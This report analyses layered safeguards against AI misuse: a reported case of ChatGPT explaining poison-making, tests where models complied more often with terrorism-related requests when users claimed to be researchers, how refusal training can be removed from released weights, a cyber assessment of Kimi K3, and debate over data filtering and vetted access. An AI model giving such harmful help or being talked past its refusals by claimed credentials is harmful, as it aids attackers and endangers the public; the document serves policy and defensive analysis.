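Real users may ask questions that safeguard tests don't cover. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that in the summer of 2025 hundreds of users asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or, less often, biological weapons. Experts who reviewed the exchanges judged some answers accurate, and ChatGPT had explained the steps at a level a high school student could follow. OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It told the Journal that it refers cases to law enforcement when it considers the danger credible.

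OpenAI's monitoring found the users, but banning a user doesn't undo the answers the model has already given. The model's failure to refuse would have done less harm if it had lacked the knowledge. The investigation can't show how often this happens, because it covers only users whom someone noticed and doesn't give the total number of such requests. Filtering is also poorly suited to simple poisons, because information about them appears in ordinary books on chemistry, medicine and crime.

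Refusals also depend heavily on what users claim about themselves. In 2026, testers sent terrorism-related requests to 27 models, most of them open-weight. The models complied 17% of the time when the user stated a wish to cause harm, and 42% of the time when the user made the same request but claimed to be a researcher. An attacker can easily make that claim, so it should carry little weight unless the developer can check it.

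The same testers found that models refused about 80% of questions about explosives but complied with about two-thirds of requests for help with planning and avoiding detection. Filtering would do little to prevent help with planning and evasion, which takes mostly general knowledge and reasoning. The models' refusal training apparently covered dangerous materials much better than the other things an attacker needs. The testers made single requests without jailbreaks, so a persistent user would probably have got more help.

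### What remains after the weights are released

Releasing the weights removes some layers immediately and makes others easy to remove:

| Layer | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Works unless the prompt or a search tool supplies the facts | The same, until someone retrains the model on the missing material |
| Refusal training | Works until a jailbreak succeeds | A little further training can remove it |
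| Guardrails | Run on the developer's servers | Run only if the person hosting the model adds them |
| Monitoring and bans | Available to the developer | Gone |
| Different rules for vetted users | Possible | Impossible to enforce |

In the earlier example, if someone removes the refusals and runs the model without a guardrail, only the data filtering remains, and they can get answers to 1,000 of the 10,000 hazardous questions instead of 5. Without the filtering, they could get answers to all 10,000.

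Kimi K3 had weak cyber safeguards to begin with. In July 2026, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model's hacking skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the safeguards did not prevent the model from trying to write exploits or carry out offensive operations.

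K3's limited ability offered more protection than its safeguards. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it reached step 17 of 32 on average. The best US models reached step 28.5, and GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at hacking, reached step 11. The network had no active defenders, and K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In 41 tasks involving flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, whereas the best models did so in 20 tasks on average.

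The testers switched off the US models' system-level safeguards, so the comparison measures the models' ability rather than what an ordinary user could get from them. Attackers using the public versions would have faced those safeguards, and K3 may have been more useful to them despite being much weaker, because it attempted the tasks.

Publishing K3's weights therefore removed few working refusals, at least for hacking, but it also left Moonshot unable to add a guardrail later or ban a user. For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot chose data removal, which at least stays with the weights.

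Once a model is public, measures outside the model matter more. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends such measures across society alongside technical safeguards. For example, a DNA supplier that screens orders can stop a dangerous one regardless of which model helped design it.

### Whether to filter hosted models

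The case for filtering pre-training data is fairly simple for open-weight models, because the other layers are easy to remove. Researchers and developers disagree about the case for filtering when a model is hosted.

Opponents of pre-training filtering object first that it deprives biologists, along with everyone else, of useful science. A guardrail can also block too much, but the developer can correct it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it admitted that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal" and that harmless requests would sometimes trigger them. Flagged biology questions went to a less capable model. Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced the looser version described earlier. A developer can't loosen a pre-training filter with too many false positives in two months without further training.

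Developers can also adjust guardrails for each user. Anthropic does this with its Mythos models, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards for a life sciences model. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that OpenAI blocks exploit writing for general users but will give trusted users access to more advanced cybersecurity work. Meta is considering tiered access for researchers who need the abilities that Muse Spark's safeguards block.

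Another objection is that a filtered model can look up the missing facts with a search tool, so the developer still needs a way to stop it from using dangerous documents. If the developer has a reliable method, the argument goes, it would also protect an unfiltered model, and the filter is unnecessary.

This objection is strong against a filter used alone but weaker against one used alongside other safeguards, because no current safeguard is reliable enough to make another redundant. The developer can also block or log particular searches, but cannot block access to knowledge stored in the model's weights.

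Supporters of data filtering cite two kinds of failure. First, safeguards can let harmful content through, as they did with persistent attackers on Muse Spark, in the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and in ChatGPT's answers about poisons. Second, someone may steal or leak the weights, which would make a hosted model downloadable.

A small chance of a leak can matter more than everyday failures. Suppose an unfiltered hosted model answers 50 of 10,000 hazardous questions, but has a 1% chance of its weights leaking, after which it answers all of them. On average it answers about 150 questions, 100 of them because of the possible leak. Better refusals and guardrails can't reduce those 100. A filter that leaves 10% of the questions answerable reduces the average to about 15. The 1% is invented, and people who think their security is much better than that can reasonably give this argument less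 weight.

### Access for vetted users

One proposal is to train a copy of the filtered model on the removed documents and offer that copy only to vetted scientists. This assumes that few people need the dangerous knowledge for legitimate work, which is more plausible for methods of increasing a virus's transmissibility than for general virology.

Under the plan, someone who jailbreaks the filtered model still reaches a model that never learned the material, whereas someone who jailbreaks Fable 5 reaches the same weights that Anthropic uses for Mythos 5. A thief who wanted the material would have to steal the unfiltered version, which the developer could keep on fewer servers with tighter security.

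One practical drawback is that the developer has to train, test and run two models. Vetting can also fail, and it favours scientists at large, well-known institutions over students and researchers elsewhere.

Instead of giving vetted users a second model, the developer could more cheaply put the removed documents in a searchable database that the filtered model can use only for approved accounts. This would make use of a weakness of filtering, since the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered questions nearly as well as unfiltered ones when the prompt contained the facts. The developer could log each search, revoke an account's access at any time, and add or remove documents without retraining.

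A database would suit facts better than skills. A biologist could look up the results of a particular experiment, but a model can't become good at hacking by looking up one document at a time. Answering a question that draws on hundreds of papers would also be harder for a model that had never trained on any of them. *Deep Ignorance* tested questions about single abstracts, so it provides little evidence on how well a filtered model would combine information from many papers.
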